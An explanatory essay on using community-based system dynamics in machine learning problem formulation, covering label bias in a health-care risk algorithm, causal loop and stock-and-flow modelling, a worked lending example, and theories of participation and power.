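# Community-based system dynamics for fairer machine learning: communities as partners or as sources of data

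## Why communities were asked to help formulate machine learning problems

In community-based system dynamics (CBSD), people who live with a problem build diagrams and computer simulations of its causes. CBSD is a branch of system dynamics, the study of how feedback, accumulation and delay produce a system's behaviour over time. Practitioners have applied it in public health, social work and ecology. Martin, Prabhakaran and three colleagues proposed bringing it into machine learning in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020). The five worked at Google, DeepMind and an organisation called System Stars. They wanted companies to use CBSD early in design, when a team decides what a machine learning system should predict. They argued that much unfairness enters at that stage and that the people it harms are seldom present.

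### Choosing what to predict

The machine learning systems discussed here learn from past records. Developers supply many cases, each containing inputs (such as a patient's age, diagnoses and prescriptions) and an outcome, called the target variable or label. An algorithm finds patterns that link the inputs to the outcome, and the resulting model estimates the outcome for new cases.

Organisations usually begin with a broad aim, such as hiring good staff, and someone has to turn that aim into a target variable, a quantity that a database holds. This step is called problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into deciding what to predict, which inputs to use, and which population the predictions should cover.

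The choice of target can make a model unfair before any training starts. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot measure personability, and so uses predicted sales figures instead. The substitute may be unevenly distributed between men and women or between racial groups, so that one group scores lower even when every prediction is accurate. Records of it may also be less accurate for some groups. Arrests, for example, are a common substitute for crime, but they reflect racial bias in policing as well as crime itself. The available data may also predict the target less well for one group than for another. Measurement errors are especially hard to catch because developers usually test a model on records with the same errors as its training data, so a model that reproduces those errors scores well.

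Sometimes the problem is the goal a model is built to serve. A university can use prediction to find the smallest discount that would persuade each applicant to enrol, a practice known as financial-aid leveraging. According to Passi and Barocas, this practice has moved aid in the United States towards wealthier applicants and away from equally qualified poorer ones. A more accurate target would not fix this, because the model already predicts what the university wants to know.

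Researchers define fairness in several ways, and *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes four popular standards. Developers may withhold attributes such as ethnicity from the model, require equal average predictions across groups, require that people who merit a favourable prediction get one at the same rate in every group, or require similar predictions for similar individuals. All four apply to predictions of a target that has already been chosen, so a model can meet one of them and still direct help to the wrong people if the target was badly chosen.

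### The health-care risk algorithm

American health systems and insurers use commercial software to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, these tools scored roughly 200 million people a year in the late 2010s. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), examined one of the largest. Outsiders can seldom inspect such software, but these researchers had its inputs, target variable and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records.

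The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Every patient got a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

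The software computed each score from the age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs in the previous year's insurance claims. It left out race. Its stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year as a proxy for those needs.

To test for bias, the researchers asked whether patients with the same score R went on to have the same average outcome Y, whatever their race:

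E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same healthcare costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

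Both results can be true because Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients' average costs were higher overall, at $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending at the same level of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, jobs and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors, but they base this on earlier literature rather than their own data.

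They also simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is more of an upper benchmark than a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't known in advance.

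In a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the target. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race as an input, and compared the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
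| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group. This group accounted for somewhat less of the total spending, which matters to a programme that exists partly to save money. Doctors' discretion had a much smaller effect. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

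After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which reproduced the result on its own records of 3,695,943 insured patients. In those records, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on records, and the researchers describe a better score in actual use as a goal for a later round of development.

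Other researchers have since tried to automate the search for a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool, AEquity, that compared the same three targets on a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and identified the least biased one. This approach is useful and needs little data, but such a tool can only rank targets that somebody has already thought of and recorded.

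### The theory behind the target

Martin and colleagues trace the error to what they call the developers' causal theories. A causal theory is a person's or group's idea of what causes a problem and how the causes connect. They find two in the health-care case. The first was that special programmes for high-risk patients would lower costs across the system. The second, which proved wrong, was that patients with greater needs would have spent more on care in the past, whatever their background.

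They give two reasons why teams make such mistakes. Most machine learning tools work on static snapshots of data, while social problems involve feedback and long delays between an action and its effects. The product managers, analysts and engineers who formulate the problem also often lack lived experience of the situations their product will affect. In *Participatory Machine Learning Using Community-Based System Dynamics*, Prabhakaran and Martin (2020) add that people with varied experience of American health care could have helped developers flag the false assumption, though nobody has tested this.

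The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect. Martin and colleagues infer the developers' beliefs from their choice of target and cite no interviews with them. Obermeyer and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for choosing cost: it was the industry's standard target, insurers already held the data, and saving money was one of the programme's goals. The Society of Actuaries also judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A team could adopt that convention without holding any view about race and medical spending.

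Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that its members negotiated their problem formulations and seldom had explicit ethical considerations in mind. Still, a team that follows a convention acts as if the theory behind it were true, and the effect on the patients is the same whether or not anyone believed the theory.

In June 2020, a longer paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), broadened the diagnosis into a criticism of product development in general. It argued that teams often lack diversity, design without regard to the wider social system, leave their causal theories unstated, and often exclude the people most vulnerable to unfair outcomes from the initial conception of a product. The paper set team diversity aside as beyond its scope and proposed CBSD to address the other problems.

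Proponents of community participation argued that every individual's causal theory is incomplete, because nobody can see a whole society or keep track of all its feedback and delays. They did not claim that communities are right where developers are wrong. Their case for participation rested on pooling these theories, which people can do only after making them explicit.

### From Forrester to community-based system dynamics

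System dynamics, the method they chose, also has a history of experts modelling other people's lives. Jay Forrester, an engineer and computer pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded it in 1956 and first applied it to industry. In *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), he showed that puzzling swings in orders and inventories came from managers' own decisions, whose effects later fed back on them.

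Forrester then turned to cities. John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, had taken the office next to his, and their conversations fed into *Urban Dynamics* (1969), which simulates how a city's businesses, housing and workforce rise and decline together. *A Systemic Shift*, an article on Forrester's place in architectural history, explains that the model equated a desirable city with an economically successful one. The book ultimately recommended demolishing low-income housing. The article mainly argues that the diagrams made political beliefs look like neutral engineering. The work also reached beyond the university through a pilot project in Lowell, Massachusetts, sponsored by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development.

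Martin and colleagues trace participatory modelling to criticism of *Urban Dynamics*. Critics objected that the book promoted the worldview of Forrester and his collaborators and neglected that of people who lived in cities. On their account, the field responded by developing group model building, in which a facilitator helps a group build a system dynamics model together.

*Introduction to Community-Based System Dynamics* (Hovmand, 2014), the opening chapter of the book that set out CBSD, gives a different account, in which the difficulty was persuasion. Donella Meadows, a biophysicist who became a journalist, recalled her frustration at watching Forrester try to explain the model's policy implications to viewers of a Boston television show. Hovmand thinks that later data have increased confidence in the early models' recommendations, and he regrets the two or three decades lost before anyone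 acted on them. Forrester concluded in 2007 that leaders cannot reverse popular policies until someone has built public support for doing so.

Group model building was one response, but it mostly served managers in companies and government. In the few community projects, it was unclear how much residents had taken part in the modelling. Hovmand and his colleagues first described community-based system dynamics (CBSD) in a 2008 conference paper, and his book presents it as a way to build the public support that Forrester had called for.

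The two histories imply different purposes for participation. If the fault in *Urban Dynamics* was its makers' worldview, residents need the power to change the model. If the fault was poor persuasion, residents could take part and come to support the conclusions while leaving the model much as the experts made it. Hovmand wants participation to go beyond persuasion, with communities jointly creating the models and deciding for themselves who belongs to the community. He also warns of a sleight of hand in which a sponsor invites residents to draw a causal map, then bases policy on a simulation only loosely related to it. At worst, he writes, this co-opts marginalised communities to protect the status quo.

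### The claim about exploitation

Near the end of their June 2020 paper, Martin and colleagues also warn that modellers must protect what marginalised groups tell them, because "models that very precisely and explicitly reflect their vulnerabilities could be exploited". They write that preventing this requires working with community members as partners, "not as mere informants" whose views supplement a model built on the causal theories of a product's funders or owners.

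The paper claims in two sentences that such a model could be exploited and that preventing this requires partnership with communities. It argues for neither point at length. It does not say who might exploit the model or how, give an example, or explain what a partner may decide that an informant may not. The word "requires" makes partnership necessary but leaves open whether it would be enough.

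## How a community's account becomes a causal model

What people can learn from a community's model depends on what its builders include, and they decide that in stages. Hovmand describes a cycle in which a group defines the problem, works out which elements of the system matter and how they connect, expresses these connections as equations, tests them, and takes over the model and its lessons. Groups often return to an earlier stage as they learn more. A community's first project may stop at defining the problem, but Hovmand expects later ones to reach simulation as more residents learn the method.

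Every stage involves a decision that people working on later stages treat as settled. Residents could make most of these decisions, but so could a facilitator, a professional modeller or the organisation paying for the work.

Facilitators usually run the sessions from instructions called scripts. Earlier facilitators mostly did not write their scripts down, and Hovmand, Andersen and colleagues (2012) describe Scriptapedia, a project to document them. *A systemic approach to identifying sustainable community-based interventions*, a protocol for work on adolescent mental health, gives a typical order. Participants share their hopes and fears about the project, sketch graphs of how things change over time, list variables that might explain the graphs, and then arrange the variables in a circle and draw connections between them.

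### Choosing the outcome to explain

The graphs over time lead to the reference mode, a graph of how the outcome that matters has changed so far and how people hope or fear it will change. Martin and colleagues divide it into the present state, the desired state and the gap between them. The reference mode limits the model's size because the group only has to include what helps to explain the gap.

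Someone has to decide which outcome to graph and over how many years. Martin and colleagues show how open this choice is with the example of a lender that uses credit scores. A bank and its customers could easily disagree about whether every score should rise over time, whether a rise is worth having if fewer people get loans, and whether financial well-being would be a better measure. In the health-care case, an insurer might have graphed total spending and patients might have graphed untreated illness, and the two graphs would have needed different models.

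According to Martin and colleagues, the people who fund and own a product typically choose which outcome to model. Martin and colleagues want those affected to be partners at this step above all, because every later step depends on the reference mode. They also warn against picking an outcome because data on it already exist, since people then confuse what is familiar and easy to measure with what is important.

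Even a project based in a community can start from an outsider's graph. A photograph in Hovmand's chapter shows Gautam Yadama introducing villagers in Boyapalle, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, to a reference mode, a graph of the problem over time, that showed fuelwood declining. The villagers may well have agreed that fuelwood was the problem, but someone had apparently chosen the graph before the session began.

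### Drawing the loops

The group then draws a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A plus sign on an arrow means that, if nothing else changes, a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall makes it lower. A minus sign means the reverse.

Beginners often read a plus sign as "good" or "more". *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) notes that many students struggle when a plus sign links two things that are both falling. Some teachers instead use the letters S and O, for "same" and "opposite".

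A feedback loop is a chain of arrows that returns to its starting point. A reinforcing loop, marked R, amplifies any change, up or down. A balancing loop, marked B, counteracts it. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, tells them apart by the number of minus signs, which is even in a reinforcing loop and odd in a balancing loop.

In Hovmand's example of commercial fishing, revenue falls as fish become scarcer. Owners respond by expanding their fleets, and larger fleets catch more fish, leaving fewer in the sea. The loop has two minus signs, one on the arrow from revenue to fleet size and one on the arrow from catch to fish stock. This makes it reinforcing, so the decline speeds up until regulators stop the fishing or the fish run out. Each owner who buys a boat to restore revenue is acting on a causal theory that leaves out the effect of the catch on the fish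 stock.

The diagram that Martin and colleagues drew for lending has one loop of each kind:

Reinforcing: borrowers → (+) payments made → (+) average credit score → (+) loans received → (+) borrowers

Balancing: borrowers → (+) loan defaults → (−) average credit score → (+) loans received → (+) borrowers

In the first loop, a reinforcing one, people who repay their loans raise their group's average score, which makes it easier for the group to borrow and build credit. In the second, defaults lower the score and cut off new loans, which also limits later defaults. The loops share two arrows, so they affect each other. Once defaults lower a group's score, fewer of its members get loans to repay, and the reinforcing loop then makes it harder for the group to borrow and build credit.

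Modellers put two short parallel lines across an arrow where the effect takes a long time to appear. Martin and colleagues put this mark on the arrow between repayment and credit score, because a borrower has to make repayments for some time before the score changes. They say that other diagrams with feedback, such as fuzzy cognitive maps, do not show delays explicitly.

At this stage the group decides, without needing data, which variables to include, which arrows to draw and which signs to give them. Martin and colleagues encourage groups to include anything relevant, even if nobody has measured it, because leaving a variable out amounts to assuming that it has no effect. Residents can therefore include factors that a database would leave out. For example, a resident who believes that fear of debt collectors keeps people from answering letters about their loans can draw an arrow between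 the two.

A finished diagram is limited in what it can prove. Hovmand says an arrow can be based on anything from conjecture to rigorous research. *Long drives and red tape*, which uses this kind of diagram to map rural veterans' access to primary care, says the arrows show relationships that participants or modellers believe exist and do not imply formal causal inference. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) likewise recommends using such diagrams to support discussion and warns against treating them as definitive maps of how a system works.

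Lam's diagram includes a loop in which favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group make it dependent on further favourable decisions and harm its long-run success. Lam adapts this loop from a standard pattern in systems thinking and concludes that affirmative action narrows gaps at first but widens them later. Many people would dispute that favourable decisions cause this harm, but the diagram shows the link with the same kind of arrow as the one from repayment to credit score.

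### Who redraws the diagram

Workshop diagrams are usually messy, and several groups may have drawn different ones, so someone, often the research team, has to tidy and merge them. In the project behind *Enablers and barriers to implementing cholera interventions in Nigeria*, researchers copied participants' diagrams into modelling software, then refined and combined the variables using their notes and interviews. When something was unclear, they checked it with two or three workshop representatives. They then merged the diagrams into three large ones, one each for community members, health-care providers and national cholera officials. Keeping these separate preserved disagreements between the three kinds of participant, but disagreements among community members were harder to preserve because the researchers decided which of their variables meant the same thing. The researchers did go back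 to participants to discuss where to intervene.

The adolescent mental health protocol also has the facilitation team, led by the modeller, review and combine the results between sessions. This saves participants a lot of tedious work. But merging "police stops" and "harassment by police" into "contact with police" changes what a model can explain, and the people who drew the original arrows may not notice.

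Language models can now do part of this work. Schoenberg and colleagues tested 11 of them on turning English sentences into causal links and on following a user's instructions. The best, gpt-4.5-preview, scored 92.9% overall, and o1 translated every causal statement correctly. An older model, gpt-4o, found all the links but, like students, had trouble with the plus sign on a link when both quantities were falling.

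A year later, Leitch (2026) ran a harder set of 53 tests in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 47 of them, including all 24 that required a full diagram from a written description. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies and would probably score at least as well.

Two kinds of error in Leitch's tests would matter a lot to a community, because they can add causal claims to its diagram that nobody made or remove claims that somebody did make. When instructions set a maximum size for the diagram, the cloud-based models added extra links 33% of the time. Some models also failed to keep an existing diagram intact while adding to it. GPT-5.1 kept it intact in all eight tests, but o4-mini did so in only one.

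These tests measure how faithfully a model turns a given text into a diagram. They don't cover cases where a user asks for a diagram of a problem without supplying anyone's account of it. The model then has to rely on its training data, which Schoenberg and colleagues warn are likely to lack the causal views of children, older adults, indigenous societies and people in places with little internet access.

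Residents could use a language model to draft and revise a causal model without waiting for an expert. However, *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow in which researchers operate the language model. They use it to identify a model's components from stakeholders' descriptions, explore different perspectives, combine the components and write the program.

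### From arrows to equations

A causal loop diagram doesn't show quantities, so modellers convert it into a stock and flow diagram to make calculations. A stock is something that accumulates, such as the number of people with a loan. Modellers draw it as a box, and draw the flows that fill or drain it as pipes with valves. If a stock counts people, its flows count people per year.

The level of a stock S at time t is its starting level plus everything that has flowed in, minus everything that has flowed out:

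S(t) = S₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (inflow(s) − outflow(s)) ds

In the lending model, one stock is the number of borrowers, O. New loans add to it at a rate r. People leave it by paying off their loans, at a rate p, or by defaulting, at a rate f:

O(t) = O₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (r(s) − p(s) − f(s)) ds

Each flow then needs an equation of its own. Martin and colleagues write the rate of repayment as

p = O · x / y

where x is the probability that a borrower repays and y is the average length of a loan in years. With 500 borrowers, a repayment probability of 0.8 and five-year loans, 80 people pay off their loans each year. The average credit score is a second stock, which repayments raise and defaults lower.

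Where a pipe starts or ends outside the model, a small cloud marks the boundary. Modellers encourage one another to "challenge" these clouds by asking whether something outside belongs inside. In the lending model, new borrowers come from one cloud, which has an unlimited supply, and people who default leave into another. Their default lowers the group's average score, but nothing else that happens to them affects the model. A resident might object that a family in default borrows from relatives, who then fall behind on their own loans. To include that, the modeller would replace the second cloud with a new stock and add an arrow from it to other people's defaults.

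Turning a causal map into a simulation takes more technical skill than drawing arrows, and researchers usually do it. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, a protocol for a hospital project, has staff draw the causal loop diagram and researchers turn it into a simulation with adjustable parameters. A modeller has to decide what counts as a stock, where the clouds go and what form each equation takes, and participants may find these choices hard to check. The simulation can also drift away from the community's map at this stage, as Hovmand warned.

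### Setting the numbers

The model then needs starting values for its stocks and a number for every parameter. *Simulating system dynamics of the HIV care continuum* describes the usual practice in health research of estimating these from the best available empirical and historical data. Where no estimate exists, Martin and colleagues suggest using values that fit the opinions of relevant stakeholders. The modeller then does a sensitivity analysis, varying these values to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a result holds across the whole range that residents consider plausible, they needn't agree on an exact figure.

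Hovmand plays down the exact numbers, arguing that when feedback drives a system, changing the strength of a link generally makes little difference to its behaviour, while changing the structure of the loops makes a large one. That is often true of the general shape of a curve, such as whether it grows or levels off, but it is a poor guide to who gains and who loses. In the lending model, two groups have identical loops, and every difference in what happens to them comes from a single number, x.

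### A small worked example

A simplified version of the lending model shows how stocks and flows can mislead intuition. It leaves out credit scores, so neither of the two loops operates, and the lender simply grants 100 loans a year. The main text of the paper has no equation for defaults, so this version adds the assumption that they follow the same pattern as repayments:

f = O · (1 − x) / y

Repayments and defaults together remove O/y borrowers a year, whatever the value of x. With five-year loans, a fifth of current borrowers leave each year, so the number of borrowers levels off at 500, when 100 leave and 100 arrive each year. At that level, 20 people default each year if x is 0.8, and 40 if x is 0.6.

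Suppose the lender doubles the loan term to ten years. Only a tenth of borrowers now leave each year, so defaults halve at once. But 100 new borrowers still arrive each year and only 50 leave at first, so the number of borrowers climbs towards 1,000. After t years it is 1,000 − 500e^(−t/10).

| Time | Borrowers | Defaults a year if x = 0.8 | Defaults a year if x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 500 | 20 | 40 |
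| Just after | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 years later | 697 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| 10 years later | 816 | 16.3 | 32.6 |
| 20 years later | 932 | 18.6 | 37.3 |
| In the long run | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |

Half of the improvement is gone after about seven years, though a lender that reviewed the policy after one year would call it a great success. The people whose defaults seemed to disappear are still in debt and haven't defaulted yet.

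Whether a group would see a failure or a lasting gain depends on its reference mode, the outcome it had graphed over time. The number of defaults a year ends up where it began, but because there are twice as many borrowers, the share of current borrowers who default each year stays at half its old level.

In the long run, this model produces 100 × (1 − x) defaults a year, whatever the loan term. Anyone who treats x as fixed is therefore assuming that longer loans cannot permanently reduce defaults. But longer loans might raise x, since spreading a debt over more years can lower the monthly payment. If doubling the term raised x from 0.6 to 0.7, defaults would settle at 30 a year instead of 40.

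### Testing two lending policies

Martin and colleagues simulated the fuller model, which includes credit scores. In their imagined scenario, a lender wants to raise its profits and lend to more people, and a machine learning system suggests two policies. One halves the minimum credit score for a loan. The other gives longer loans to people with lower scores. The first only changes a parameter, while the second adds a balancing loop to the model.

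The simulation ran for 20 years, and the policies began at year 10. It followed two groups that differed only in their probability of repayment, which was 0.8 for Group A and 0.6 for Group B. Both started with an average credit score of 550.

Profits rose almost identically under either policy, but credit scores differed much more. With the lower threshold, Group A's average score kept rising and the gap between the groups widened. With longer loans, both groups' scores improved, especially Group B's, though a gap remained. Martin and colleagues explain that a lower threshold brings in more borrowers and therefore more defaults, and that each default carries a large penalty. Longer loans slow the rate of default and give people more time to build up their scores.

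The result supports the illustration's main point, that a lender watching only its profits could not tell which policy was better for Group B. It is weaker evidence that the lower threshold did harm. Group B also fell behind with no policy, and the curves for that case are so close to the threshold policy's curves that they are barely visible.

The case for longer loans also depends on the loan terms used in the simulation. The model starts with ten-year loans, and the second policy multiplies this term by up to five for people with low scores. Under the formula in the paper's appendix, a group with an average score of 550 would get loans of about 46 years. The simulation stops ten years after the policy begins, so if defaults follow the pattern in the worked example, most of the postponed ones would occur after the period shown in the graph.

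Borrowers might also ask what the higher scores cost them. The profit calculation assumes an average payment of $1,000 a month per borrower, which adds up to $120,000 over ten years and $552,000 over 46. A graph of household savings could make the improvement in credit scores look much less attractive.

Martin and colleagues cite the result as an example of a well-known property of systems, that structural changes tend to have stronger long-term effects than changes to parameters. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two policies differ in size as well as in kind. Making loans four or five times as long is a much more drastic change than halving a threshold that the average member of each group had already cleared at the start.

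The researchers built the lending model themselves, without any borrowers, to explain the method, and they call it deliberately simple. The simulation therefore shows what system dynamics can do, but it does not test whether community members would have improved the model. A different model, of health diagnosis, in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* by Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2023), grew out of a workshop at a Data for Black Lives conference.

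The model assumes that the probability of repayment, x, is a fixed trait of each group. Martin and colleagues explain in a footnote that x stands for everything unobserved that affects a person's ability to repay, such as income and education. But people in Group B might say that they default because lenders charge them more, or because their employers cut their hours without notice. If so, x depends on how lenders and employers behave, and the model should have arrows leading into x. The policies worth testing would then include lower interest rates and steadier hours, which the original model cannot represent as ways to raise x. A lender could also use the original model to decide which groups to avoid.

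### Causal models without loops

Researchers were already using causal diagrams to study fairness before anyone proposed using CBSD. Many used causal Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each variable's values depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Others used structural causal models, which give each variable an equation. Researchers normally draw both without loops, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

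In Lam's network for lending, a person's race affects their creditworthiness. A lender measures creditworthiness through income and credit history, and a machine learning model uses those records to decide on the loan. Creditworthiness and the decision both affect whether the person later defaults. With this network, researchers can separate any direct effect of race on the decision from an effect that passes through creditworthiness, and people can argue about which of the two is unfair. But the network cannot show that a default becomes part of the credit history used for later loans, because an arrow from default back to credit history would close a loop, which this kind of network does not allow.

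Bayesian networks can represent feedback. As *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) explains, a dynamic Bayesian network has a separate copy of each variable for each point in time. This year's default can then affect next year's credit score without any arrow pointing back in time. The drawing grows with every year added, though, while a causal loop diagram shows the same feedback in a few arrows.

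A compact drawing matters when the people making it are not specialists. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* cites studies in which people who drew causal models of real-world phenomena often included loops or two-way arrows. But in an earlier experiment that allowed loops, participants seldom drew any. People may see feedback more readily in situations they know than in a laboratory task, which would be a reason to use causal loop diagrams in community work.

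Martin and colleagues also prefer system dynamics because it comes with established ways for groups to build models together, whereas Bayesian networks and structural causal models are only modelling tools. This argument is based more on existing practice than on mathematics, since a facilitator could also help residents draw a Bayesian network.

Groups that choose loops give up a useful test. A network without loops implies that certain variables should be unrelated once others are known. In Lam's basic network, which does not yet include a lending decision, race should not help predict default once creditworthiness is known. If good data show that it does, the network is wrong. A causal loop diagram has no comparable rule, so its builders have to turn it into a simulation and compare the output with the reference mode. Even then, quite different sets of loops can produce the same curve.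 A lender's model with a fixed x and a community's model with arrows leading into x could both fit ten years of credit scores, and the two sides would still have to argue about which to act on.

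## What separates a partner from an informant

When data cannot settle whether to act on a lender's model or a community's, whoever has authority over the project decides. Martin and colleagues want developers to work "as partners with impacted stakeholders", but they do not list the decisions that partners share. Other writers on participation come closer to listing them.

### Participation that grows

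Hovmand treats participation as something that changes over time. At the low end, people are passive sources of information who answer a survey or suggest links for a diagram. Later they help make decisions about the model, and eventually the community organises and acts on what it has learned. Someone might sit quietly through one meeting, watching how the facilitator responds to people, then speak up at the next and end up leading the group. Hovmand's chapter shows students from Ritenour High School leading a daylong workshop in St. Louis, several years after they first took part in one.

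He therefore counts a project as successful if it moves people from supplying information towards making decisions. If they finish at about the level where they started, the project has failed as CBSD, even if it produced an excellent model.

Hovmand expects communities to start with little influence because few know any system dynamics. He expects that influence to grow over several projects, with different residents in each. This is reasonable for a university group that stays in one city for a decade, but harder to apply to a company building one product, because the company can promise residents more influence in the next project and then never return.

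His warning about a sleight of hand concerns a different failure, in which policy rests on a simulation only loosely related to the residents' map. This can happen without anyone lying, because the residents remember drawing a map, the sponsor remembers paying for the workshops, and both believe that the community informed the policy. The sponsor can also claim the community's support for the result.

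In the lending example, a modeller who lacks data on interest rates and working hours could replace the borrowers' arrows with a fixed probability of repayment, and the lender could still describe the simulation as built with borrowers. Machine learning adds another step where borrowers' contributions can be lost, because developers have to turn what they learn from the simulation into a target variable and a set of inputs. Borrowers could recognise their ideas in the simulation but still have no influence on the predictions.

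### Two meanings of "informant"

The word "informant" implies a higher status in philosophy than in CBSD research. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig distinguished informants from sources of information. A source of information is anything that lets an observer work something out, such as the rings in a tree stump or a visitor's wet coat. An informant is a person who tells others something and whom they treat as someone who knows it.

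Miranda Fricker used the distinction between an informant and a source of information in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She argued that listeners wrong a speaker when prejudice makes them give the speaker's word too little credit. They then treat someone who could have been an informant as a mere source of information. She saw nothing wrong with learning about the weather from a visitor's coat, as long as one would also take the visitor's word for it.

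Hovmand's "source of information" fits Craig's vocabulary, but the phrase "mere informants" in Martin and colleagues' warning does not. That phrase refers to people who supply information for a model that others define and control, though the modellers may believe everything they are told.

A lender who studies a borrower's repayment record treats her as a source of information. If an analyst asks why she missed three payments, believes her answer and adds it to the model, the borrower is an informant in Craig's sense. She becomes a partner only when she also helps decide what the model is for and what happens to it. Believing her would remedy the injustice that Fricker describes but leave the lender in full control.

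### Ranking participation by power

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein published an article that described citizen participation in American urban programmes as a ladder with eight rungs. The two lowest, manipulation and therapy, are ways for officials to manage people while appearing to involve them. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

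Arnstein's ladder measures how organisers distribute power, which *The urban right to AI* (2026) contrasts with counting attendees. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) quote Arnstein's judgment that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". They also quote a French poster from 1968 that conjugates "to participate" through "I", "you" and "we" and ends with "they profit".

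Partnership is only the sixth rung of Arnstein's ladder. Partners negotiate and share decisions with those in power, so either side may be able to block the other. On the two rungs above, citizens have the dominant say (delegated power) or run the programme themselves (citizen control). Martin and colleagues therefore ask for less than community control when they ask companies to treat community members as partners.

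*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of participation by the relationship between developers and everyone else. Participation as work covers people who label images for pay, solve picture puzzles to log in to a website, or produce traffic data by carrying a phone. They improve machine learning systems, often without consent, acknowledgement or payment. Participation as consultation means short projects in which designers ask people for their views at particular stages. Participation as justice means long-term relationships based on trust and mutual benefit.

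Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations present weak or exploitative involvement as real participation. Their examples from other fields include international development agencies that manufacture local consent and planning processes that make unjust building projects look legitimate. They also doubt that companies can practise participation as justice, since a company wants a product it can take to new markets at little extra cost, while partnerships take constant work in each place.

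Their definition of justice concerns the length and quality of a relationship more than who makes the decisions. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises the same category more strictly, as relationships in which communities help determine whether and how developers build a model. The stricter version is more useful here, because a company could be friendly and generous to a community for ten years without giving it any say in those decisions.

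It is unclear where the CBSD proposal belongs in this scheme. Sloane and colleagues cite it where they define consultation, but with a "cf." that may mark it as either an example or a contrast. Birhane and colleagues list "joint problem formulation" among public consultation methods and cite the CBSD proposal for it. Prabhakaran and Isaac co-wrote both the proposal and that list. The reference is made in passing, but it suggests that readers cannot tell from the method's name alone how much power participants get.

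### What projects have given participants

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems. They recorded why each project involved people, what those people could influence, who chose them and how they took part.

| What the project did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants help shape the user interface | 80 |
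| Had its leaders choose most of the participants | 74 |
| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took participants' input on the model, such as its inputs, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Involved participants early on in deciding how they would take part | 0 |

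The zero for ruling out AI is partly due to how Delgado and colleagues chose papers. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, and a team that dropped AI at its participants' request would probably not have written one. Their search does not explain the result in the last row, since any of these projects could have asked people how they wanted to take part.

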